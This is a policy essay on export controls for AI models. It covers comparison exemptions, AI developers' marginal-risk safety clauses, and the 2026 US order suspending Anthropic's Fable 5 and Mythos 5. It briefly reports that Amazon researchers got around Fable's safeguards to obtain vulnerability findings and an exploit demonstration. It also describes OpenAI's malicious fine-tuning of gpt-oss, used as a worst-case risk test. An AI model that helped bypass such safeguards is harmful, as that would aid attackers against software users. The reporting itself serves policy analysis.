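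It is less clear that Wilson was trying to get ahead of a control in 2013. The State Department had never enforced its munitions rules against files posted online, so he may not have expected it to start.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015 for the right to post its files without prior approval. It argued that blocking them was absurd because websites such as The Pirate Bay already carried them. Davis (2016) rejected this argument, writing for the majority of an appeals court in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*. The organisation also wanted to post new files. A temporary ban could be lifted later, but any files posted while the case continued would stay online "essentially forever", even if the organisation eventually lost. The dissenting judge saw no immediate danger, partly because many of the files were widely available and the world was already full of small arms.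 Davis replied that the world was not yet full of people who could make untraceable guns with almost no technical skill.

In June 2018, the State Department settled the case and agreed to let Defense Distributed publish. The organisation said it would start publishing on 1 August. Gun-control groups asked a judge in Texas to stop the release, and he refused on the afternoon of Friday 27 July. The State Department issued the licence within ninety minutes, and Wilson started uploading that evening.

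Blackman writes that Wilson's lawyers thought publishing first had "preempted any argument about irreparable harm". People who ask for an emergency order must show that they would otherwise suffer harm that a later ruling could not repair. If the files were already public, the lawyers could argue that an order would prevent nothing. This account describes a release timed to weaken the case for a court order, though it is a lawyer's explanation rather than Wilson's, and Wilson had a government licence when he published.

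The tactic did not persuade Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, where a group of states had filed another suit. He blocked the government's decision on 31 July, and Defense Distributed took the files down. On 27 August, Lasnik (2018), in *State of Washington et al v. United States Department of State*, gave four reasons why the files' earlier appearance online did not settle the matter:

- Nobody had shown how easy the files were to find. A skilled searcher might locate a copy in a remote part of the internet, but that did not make posting them on Defense Distributed's own site harmless.
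- Nobody had shown that the government had approved the earlier postings. Without approval, the files were not in the "public domain" under the munitions rules and remained under control.
- Defense Distributed had not yet released many of its files, and it would develop more.
- Its long fight for the right to publish, and the alarm this caused among officials and advocacy groups, suggested that further publication would make a difference.

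The federal government also defended its decision by saying that the items it was decontrolling, mainly ordinary small firearms, were "already commonly available". The US District Court for the Western District of Washington rejected this defence in its *Order Invalidating July 27, 2018, Temporary Modification and Letter* (2019) because officials had not considered the particular dangers of printed guns, which metal detectors can miss, or explained why they no longer believed their earlier warnings. The court cancelled the licence and the rule change, and said that Wilson's early upload made no difference to its analysis.

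Wilson got much of what he wanted. Blackman told the Austin American-Statesman (*3D printer gun plans proliferate despite court action*, 2018) that people had downloaded the files thousands of times and reposted them in "countless other places". But the release did not end the legal control. BIS now regulates such files, even after someone posts them.

Lasnik's point about government approval matters most for AI weights. Under the munitions rules he applied, releasing a file without approval did not lift the control on that file, let alone on similar files. The EAR's general definition of "published" does not require government approval, so the leaked LLaMA weights might have qualified.

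### Have AI developers done the same?

Neither case involved someone publishing one product to get the controls on another lifted. Defense Distributed sold a milling machine that could make gun parts from its files, so it had a commercial reason to want the files to circulate. But the State Department had never restricted exports of the machine.

AI companies have publicly given different reasons from Zimmermann's for releasing weights. Meta cited helping researchers, and Z.ai cited winning users. These statements can't rule out a hidden motive, because a developer that published to escape a control would have good reason to keep quiet about it, as Zimmermann did about wanting PGP to spread abroad.

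Since June 2026, people have argued openly that publishing a model would protect it from export orders. On 12 June, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers because the Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and it had no way to filter users by nationality. *Fable & Mythos, Export Control, and the Case for Openness* (2026), an essay by the French consultancy inno3, draws on the publication exemption to suggest that developers might open their models to keep distributing them, and that openness could become the norm for companies that want to sell outside the United States. The essay names no developer that has published a model for this reason.

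The argument works best for a developer that publishes before any order arrives. Once officials have ordered a company to keep foreigners away from a model, posting the weights publicly would at least invite a legal fight. Developers who believe inno3 therefore have a reason to publish before officials have decided whether a model is dangerous.

But publishing is an expensive way to insure against a control. Suppose a closed model would earn $100 million a month for a year. If the developer publishes it at the start, it earns only a fifth of that income, $240 million, from hosting. If it keeps the model closed and an order shuts it down for two months, it earns $1 billion. Publishing pays only if the developer expects to lose more than 9.6 of the twelve months to a shutdown.

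This may help explain why Anthropic did not respond by publishing its models, which it could not have undone if the order were later lifted. OpenAI did not publish GPT-5.6 either, although it agreed soon afterwards to let the government approve every customer, according to the newspaper Dawn.

The orders did make some customers more interested in open models. Dawn quotes the co-founder of an AI music company calling the loss of Mythos "a powerful moment" for seeing open source as an alternative. It also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on the routing service OpenRouter fell from 55 percent to 33 percent between January and June. But most of that period came before the orders, and customers were already looking for cheaper models.

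Developers also can't be sure the protection would last. BIS could amend its definition of "published" to keep powerful weights under control, as it did with printable gun files. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if governments consider models like Mythos risky, China will not want them to be open either.

Meta recently stepped back from open models despite the exemption for open weights, which is evidence that the exemption has not been a strong incentive. Dawn describes France's Mistral as largely alone among Western companies in championing open models, though this is slightly overstated given OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's coalition.

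Meta's retreat shows only that an exemption from the 2025 control, which the government never enforced, did not outweigh the company's reasons for keeping a model closed. An exemption would matter more now that the government has restricted particular models. Meta's plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 would fit that incentive, because the White House's voluntary review reportedly excludes open-weight models. But Meta was publishing Llama models years before any such review existed.

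## Do AI developers' own safety policies contain the same rule?

Many AI companies have promised, in frontier safety policies, to add safeguards to a model or hold it back once it can do certain dangerous things. Such policies became common after a May 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). These policies are mostly voluntary, and each company writes and amends its own.

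OpenAI and Anthropic have reserved the right to consider what rivals are doing when deciding how much protection their own models need. Neither company's clause takes effect automatically, whereas the American comparison exemption would have. But both clauses are broader than the exemption in one respect, because a rival's model can count even if the rival has never published its weights.

Both companies rely on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what is already possible. If a rival already gives the same dangerous help to anyone who asks, extra safeguards on a company's own model protect few people.

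### OpenAI's exception

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" one could open new routes. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three more conditions:

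- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back up that claim.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews.

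The last condition limits how far safeguards can fall. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards scored 90 out of 100 and a rival's scored 60. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 61 but no further. If the rival had adopted the same clause, it could not use OpenAI's 61 as a reason to drop below 60, so the two companies could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. But if a third developer released a dangerous model with safeguards that scored 20, both could go down to 21, provided they judged that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. In practice no such score exists, and each company could sincerely believe its own safeguards were better.

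OpenAI can't trigger the exception by releasing a model itself, and a rival would gain nothing by triggering it for OpenAI. The exception therefore gives developers little reason to release early. It gives OpenAI a stronger incentive to conclude that its rivals have been careless, since that would save it money.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI took these steps without waiting for competitors to do the same. The conditions above come from the April 2025 version of the framework, and the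 rewrite could keep, narrow or remove the exception.

### Anthropic's marginal-risk analysis

Anthropic issued version 3 of its policy in February 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had dropped its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first".

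The exception is older than this coverage suggests. Anthropic had already said in a footnote to version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3 made this reasoning the basis of the whole policy.

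Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from the more demanding measures it recommends to the whole industry. The first group includes its existing protections against helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, so these would still apply if a rival were careless. The second group includes security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the weights of more capable models.

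Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. If it considers the risk from the whole industry's systems high, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds of marginal risk, the report must also cover:

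- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- any benefits of keeping its models available or building better ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must approve it too. Anthropic can redact the public version, for example to protect trade secrets, but must disclose that it has done so. Readers might therefore learn that a comparison with rivals influenced the decision without seeing the evidence for that comparison.

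Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not promise to keep its safeguards better than those of the rival it cites. If it falls short of the measures it plans to take in any case, the main checks are disclosure and the extra approvals.

### What happens when Anthropic loses its lead

The closest thing to a comparison exemption in Anthropic's policy is a commitment that applies only while the company is ahead. It covers models that cross a threshold for automating AI research, which Anthropic defines partly as a doubling in the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

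Suppose Anthropic needs nine months of safety work to make that argument but is only six months ahead. When a competitor catches up, Anthropic may proceed with three months of work unfinished, even if the competitor has no safeguards. The competitor doesn't have to publish or sell its model.

Under a second commitment, if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic must match or exceed their precautions and delay its own models until it does. This commitment does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make that argument.

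Anthropic amended the policy several times in 2026. In April it stated explicitly that it may pause even when no commitment requires it to, and it gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. In July it clarified that it will not treat the threshold for automated research as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. The clarification also limits when the commitments about competitors apply.

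On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing and notes that a day earlier the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The duty to delay would still require clear evidence that no competitor was close, which is hard to get because companies keep their unreleased models secret.

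On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes its recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, though he considers stopping or pausing AI development itself infeasible and undesirable. If a rival releases a comparable model during the pause, Anthropic could cite it as a reason to resume releases. Whether it does so will be better evidence of how its policy works than the text alone.

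### Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai

Google DeepMind tied its safeguards to what other developers do, but in more general terms. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* said that some precautions lose much of their value to society if other developers don't take them, and that the company's own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind set no test for deciding when rivals had fallen short and did not promise to announce a change made for this reason, so it kept more discretion than OpenAI or Anthropic gave themselves.

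Meta included the comparison in its definition of the highest risk level. Its *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, covered catastrophic outcomes that were "net new", meaning that people could not already cause them with existing tools and resources. A model reached the highest risk level only if it would uniquely enable such an outcome. If a rival's freely available model already enabled the same outcome, Meta's model would not reach that level, so Meta would have no safeguard to relax and no exception to announce.

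*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends basing the precautions for an open model on how it compares with the most advanced closed models. It was written by staff of the safety organisation Concordia AI and of Z.ai, which releases most of its models openly. An open model that exceeds the closed models should get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that equals them should get standardised tests, and one well below them needs only lighter measures.

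Under this approach, a model can qualify for lighter treatment simply because closed models have improved. The best open models trail the frontier by only months, so one that matched it in January might count as well below it by the following January, even though its capabilities hadn't changed. The comparison is also questionable because closed models come with safeguards and monitoring. A criminal who can't get help from them may still gain a lot from a weaker model without those protections.

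In addition to the comparison, Tse and colleagues recommend suspending a release that crosses certain red lines. They also recommend setting lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones because users can remove an open model's safeguards. They cite GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

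### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Chinese models before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed that someone would remove the model's safeguards after release, so they tested the most dangerous version they could make.

They called this malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they let the model search the web and rewarded it for doing well on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions, in which the model has to break into a practice system. They then compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and of open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.

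The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. Zhang reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on a biology test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models performed about as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models but did not substantially advance them.

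The Chinese models helped justify the release by making the added risk look small, but the release probably did not depend on them. OpenAI's framework let it release a model that stayed below High even if no comparable open model existed, and OpenAI did not need its exception for rivals' releases. Wallace and colleagues wrote only that the results contributed to the decision. Internal records could show whether OpenAI would have gone ahead without the Chinese models.

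The close scores are also weaker evidence than they look. The best models on the laboratory test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance. If a test is nearly too easy for every model, it can't reveal large differences between them. And equal scores don't mean equal risk, because OpenAI could monitor o3's users and block their accounts.

OpenAI had also tried to keep dangerous material out of the model's training data, a safeguard that users can't simply switch off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that Wallace and colleagues found this filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, although it has worked better in other studies. The case for release therefore depended heavily on how capable the model was. OpenAI could not withdraw the model if the tests had missed something, and people were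 later downloading it more than three million times a month.

### The case for measuring marginal risk

The best-known defence of this approach is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024). They argued that many studies of open models measured the wrong thing. A researcher might show that a model can explain how to do something dangerous, but the model has added little if a search engine gives the same explanation.

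They proposed that anyone claiming an open model is dangerous should work through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of how much open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

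For example, a model may write more convincing fraudulent emails, but they still have to get past spam filters, and the victim's bank may still block the payment. If those defences work equally well against emails written by people and by models, more convincing emails add less harm than a test of the model's writing would suggest.

Kapoor and colleagues found that, for several kinds of misuse, researchers had too little evidence to say how much risk open models added. They did not conclude that the models were safe, and they thought open models had clearly worsened the problem of fake intimate images of real people. Their argument favours releasing a model when it gives criminals nothing new, because withholding it would then deprive researchers and small companies of a useful tool without improving safety.

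The method depends on everyone using the same baseline, which often doesn't happen. Zhang notes that a shared baseline is difficult to establish, and Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing ones. A developer who wants a reassuring result can choose a strong baseline, such as by including a closed model that few criminals could misuse.

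### How small increases add up

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can accumulate over many releases, even if each release looks acceptable on its own. Each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

Suppose the models already available pose a risk of 100, and developers may release any model that raises the total by no more than 5 percent. The first release raises it to 105. The second developer measures from 105, so its model is allowed to raise the risk to 110.25. The risk is about 128 after five releases, 163 after ten, and 208 after fifteen. It has more than doubled, although every developer has kept to the limit and can truthfully say its own model added little.

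Imprecise tests can produce the same result without any such allowance. If evaluators can't reliably detect a difference smaller than 5 percent, a developer whose model is 4 percent more dangerous will report no measurable increase. OpenAI's exception is open to this problem because it permits changes that do not "meaningfully" increase overall risk. A company could make several such changes, each too small to matter by itself.

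The example exaggerates the problem if society adapts between releases. Software companies can fix the flaws that one generation of models finds before the next arrives, and some added capability won't help a criminal who still lacks materials or skill. But defences may fall behind, and Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend has changed what is safe to release.

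Defenders of marginal risk reply that one developer's refusal may not stop the series. Suppose the fifteen releases come from five developers, with one release a month in total, and one developer drops out. The other four make twelve releases in the same fifteen months, and the risk reaches about 180 instead of 208. It passes 200 less than four months later than it would have with all five. As with the unilateralist's curse, the outcome depends on the developers most willing to go ahead. The one that drops out loses its revenue and perhaps its influence over the others, which is essentially Anthropic's argument for version 3 of its policy.

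This reply assumes that the other four can take each step without the fifth, and it is much weaker if they mostly imitate the leader. If only the leading developer can build a model that exceeds the baseline, and the others need its published weights to catch up, then its refusal to publish keeps the risk at 100 until someone else can exceed the baseline, which may take a year or more. The leader therefore usually can't claim, as a trailing developer fairly can, that its restraint would change little.

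## What does it cost to control what others already offer?

Supporters of lifting controls say that controlling one company's model when others offer something similar achieves little and does a lot of harm. Their best evidence comes from June 2026, when the US government required for 18 days that Anthropic's two newest models have export licences.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

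On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export either model to any country or release it to any foreign national. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern could deploy the models. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. In response to the letter, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

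Lutnick relied on a power to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence, and on a law allowing interim controls on emerging technology, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. He did not use the 2025 control on model weights, so that control's comparison exemption did not apply.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have invoked the publication exemption. That argument seems weak, because the public could use Fable through a hosted service but had never had its weights. The essay's better argument is that giving users access may not count as an export at all, because they send prompts and get answers without ever seeing the model's weights or code. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

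Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, letting around 100 organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. In July, Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions, according to The National Law Review.

### Who paid for the shutdown?

Security teams lost a tool they were already using. Mythos had found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them high or critical in severity, according to InfoQ (2026). The National Security Agency, which was using the latest version, also lost access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). About 100 security professionals asked the government to reverse the order, writing in an open letter that it had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", as quoted in The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts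 say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*.

Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders should assume attackers already had frontier models or earlier ones that were almost as powerful. He said attackers, unlike defenders, don't follow government policy. If he's right, the order weakened only defenders.

The order may also have pushed some users towards models with less oversight, which Gomes warns such restrictions can do. Anthropic required Fable's customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. It stopped receiving this data from anyone who switched to an open model.

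Foreign governments took the shutdown as a warning about relying on American technology. At a G7 lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, French President Emmanuel Macron said that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, this would hurt both the economies building on American AI and the companies selling it. Fortune (2026) reported renewed calls in Europe for "sovereign AI", or models and computing infrastructure under European control. The order also conflicted with the administration's own programme to sell complete American AI systems to allies, which Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes as a key part of White House policy.

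Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours open-source development, says the model came within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price. Z.ai's founder publicly lamented the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models". The company can't have built the model in response to the order, because training takes months, but the order was very good publicity for it.

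It is harder to show that many customers switched. Fortune (2026) reported that more American businesses were talking about open models after the shutdown. The three big American developers' share on OpenRouter fell 22 points between January and June, but if the decline was steady, only about 2 of those points came during the 18 days of the order. Weekly figures for Fable's former users would show whether the order sped up the decline and whether those users came back in July.

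A control may not have to do as much damage as the June order did. That order took effect at once, covered allies as well as adversaries, and left Anthropic no time to build a way of checking nationality. With a month's notice and an exemption for allied countries, most customers might have noticed nothing. But the order lasted only 18 days, which is too short for a customer to rebuild its products around another company's model. A control lasting a year would probably have driven many more customers away for good.

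### Did the government lift the order because of rival models?

From the first day, Anthropic claimed that what the model had done in the report was "widely available from other models", naming OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit.

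US officials gave different reasons for lifting the controls. While the order was in force, White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue so that the control could end. Lutnick cited appropriate safeguards and an evaluation of "diversion risks" in the letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Diversion risk is the risk that a model reaches people or uses the government wants to exclude.

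Four days later Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions because Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

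None of these reported reasons concerns rival models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that China was getting closer to a competitor to Mythos, but only as background. Anthropic and the order's critics argued that comparable models were already available, but no official is known to have publicly adopted that argument.

The availability of comparable models could still have influenced the decision. Lutnick's public announcement referred to the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models, a phrase vague enough to cover a judgement that adversaries had alternatives. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials. The Commerce Department's internal evaluation might settle the question.

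A rival's release of a comparable model in June would not have guaranteed that officials lifted the controls on Fable, because no rule required them to consider it. Anthropic had a better chance of getting the controls lifted by satisfying officials' safety concerns. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government expanded early access to future models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security.

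An automatic exemption would have given the government less leverage. If the test had been whether a published model could do what Fable did in Amazon's report, Fable would have qualified for the exemption immediately because of Kimi K2.7, and Anthropic would have had no legal reason to make the fix. Critics can reply that the fix was hardly worth having. By Anthropic's account, the technique had only enabled routine defensive work, and the new classifier blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one did.

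### Whom does withholding delay?

The critics' main claim is that restrictions slow defenders down more than the adversaries they are aimed at. Commey turns this claim into a mathematical model. When a developer withholds a powerful model, sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies look for a substitute, and so do defenders such as software maintainers and small organisations. Each group finds one at a constant average rate λ per year, so the share that has a substitute after *t* years is

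1 − e^(−λ*t*)

In Commey's baseline, the rate is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. These are illustrative assumptions, not estimates from data.

| | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of finding a substitute, per year | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average wait | 12.6 months | 17.1 months |
| Share with a substitute after one year | 61% | 50% |
| Share still without one | 39% | 50% |

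If the developer had published the weights at the start, everyone in both groups would have had the model by the end of the year, including the 39 percent of adversaries and 50 percent of defenders who would otherwise have had no access. Withholding gives adversaries an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. With these rates the advantage is modest. Under Commey's formula, when later years are given less weight, adversaries gain about two months more access than defenders over the whole future.

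The result also depends on how useful the model is to each group. Commey assumes it is slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). Multiplying these values by the share of each group that still lacks a substitute gives 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders, so publication still helps defenders more. But if the model were more than about 28 percent more useful to adversaries than to defenders, publication would help adversaries more over a one-year horizon, even though more of them already had a substitute.

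A third group, opportunistic attackers, is a strong reason not to publish. They have few resources and would misuse a powerful model if it were easy to get, but would not go to much trouble to find one. They would almost never find a substitute, so publication gives them almost the full benefit of the model.

Once Commey accounts for these attackers, the wider benefits of access and the impossibility of recalling published weights, immediate release is no longer the best choice in the baseline. The best of four policies is to give the model to selected defenders for about 1.7 years and then publish it with safeguards. Publishing it with safeguards at once is a close second, followed by keeping it behind a hosted service. Publishing it with minimal restrictions is clearly the worst.

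Immediate publication with safeguards came out best in 44 percent of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions, the head start for defenders in 31 percent and permanent control in 18 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose to test, so they are not probabilities. Permanent control was best in 8 percent of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32 percent with wider ones.

The case for decontrol is strongest when the adversary already has a substitute. Withholding the model then does nothing to that adversary, while defenders go without. Even so, Commey finds that publication with safeguards is better only if

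*b* + *d* > *m* + ρ*I*

where *b* is the yearly benefit of wider access, *d* the harm that defenders prevent with the model, *m* the added opportunistic misuse and *I* the one-time cost of making an irreversible release. The discount rate ρ converts that cost into a yearly amount. With the baseline values, *b* is 0.26, *m* is about 0.21 and ρ*I* is about 0.13. Publication therefore needs defenders to prevent at least 0.08 a year of harm, in the same artificial units. An adversary's substitute weakens the argument for control a great deal, but someone still has to show that defenders would use the model well.

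Commey's comparison only partly fits the June order. The worry about irreversible release is weaker here than in Commey's model, because lifting an export control doesn't publish anything and Anthropic kept Fable's weights throughout. Before the order, Fable was available only through a hosted service with monitoring and safeguards, which is the most restrictive policy Commey considers. The government removed that service too, which makes the complaint about defenders stronger than it is in Commey's model.

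### What if the policy changes the rates?

Commey assumes that these rates don't depend on the policy a government chooses. Adversaries and defenders in the analysis decide how hard to look for a substitute, but a stricter control doesn't make them look harder, and no developer publishes a model to get a control lifted. The incentive argument is about such responses to policy, which Commey leaves to future work.

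Suppose a rule promises to lift controls once a comparable model is available, and this leads companies to publish substitutes at an extra rate of 0.2 a year. Both groups can download these substitutes, so their rates rise to 1.15 and 0.90. After one year, 68 percent of adversaries have a substitute rather than 61 percent, and their average wait falls from 12.6 months to 10.4. Officials who then measured availability would find a stronger case for lifting controls, partly because of their own rule.

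Lifting a control because a comparable model is available resembles paying a ransom. Once kidnappers have taken a hostage, paying may be the best choice available, but people who are known to pay invite more kidnappings. Similarly, lifting the control on a particular model can be right once a good substitute exists, but promising in advance to lift it can be a mistake, because the promise may encourage someone to leak or release a substitute. Commey's model helps with deciding whether to lift a control, but not with whether to promise it in advance.

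Controls can also have the opposite effect, because they give people a reason to build substitutes. R Street reports that the Japanese developer Sakana AI designed Fugu, a system that coordinates several AI models, specifically to work around restrictions on access. Sakana says Fugu matched Mythos and Fable. European governments that put money into sovereign AI after June would be doing something similar on a larger scale. If strict controls added 0.2 a year to the adversaries' rate and an exemption added nothing, keeping the control, rather than the exemption, would shorten the adversaries' delay by two months.

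Slightly more evidence currently supports this second effect. No AI developer is known to have published a model to get a control lifted, whereas Sakana reportedly built a product in response to restrictions. But a single product, with performance reported by its developer, is weak evidence, and no enforced exemption has yet tested the incentive to publish.

### When is a substitute good enough?

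In Commey's model, a group either has an adequate substitute or doesn't. In practice, the answer varies with the task and the user.

Whether comparable models are available depends on the task, as Anthropic's statements show. Anthropic said that many models could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report, but that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. If both claims are true, the availability of comparable models was a good argument for restoring Fable, provided its safeguards held, but a poor one for lifting the controls on Mythos. Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so any bypass that opened up Fable's full abilities would have made it as hard to replace as Mythos.

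The Wall Street Journal reported a security firm's claim that GLM-5.2 had already equalled Mythos, although Fortune was sceptical. A writer for Lawfare thought it somewhat likely that open-weight models would reach similar capabilities in "a year or two". Most estimates of the gap between open and closed models are shorter, at four to eight months.

The R Street Institute argues that people can make up for weaker models by using many at once. After Anthropic announced an earlier version of Mythos in April, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software using older open-weight models. Aisle compared its method to "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere". But flaws in software are easier to find when somebody has just shown that they exist. A fairer test would use code that nobody had searched recently and count the false alarms.

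Cheaper models also let attackers make more attempts. According to Commey, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that a long simulated cyberattack would cost about $85 at advertised prices with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could try 71 times with DeepSeek. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be about 97 percent. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a model that lacks a necessary skill will probably fail every time. Repeated failures may also alert the target.

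A model that anyone can download may still need hardware that few people own. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, while the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss runs on one with 80 gigabytes of memory. A foreign ministry could buy the hardware for K3, but a small hospital probably could not. The hospital could pay a hosting company to run the model, but it would have to trust that company with its data. Criminals could also rent K3, but the host might notice what they were doing.

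Law-abiding organisations also need to know that they can keep using a model. Fortune points out that American companies using Chinese models risk their reputations, and that the government might later forbid it. These companies may also need someone responsible for security updates. Attackers have much less reason to worry about any of this. A Chinese open model can therefore be an adequate substitute for an attacker but not for a bank, which supports Commey's assumption that adversaries find substitutes faster. A control can therefore still harm the people who obey it even when a comparable model is available to download.

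Opportunistic attackers pose the hardest problem for people who defend lifting controls. Someone who might try a criminal request in an app already on their phone may never install an open model and remove its safeguards. Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so many such users could have taken advantage of an easy way around its safeguards, even if equally capable software was free elsewhere.

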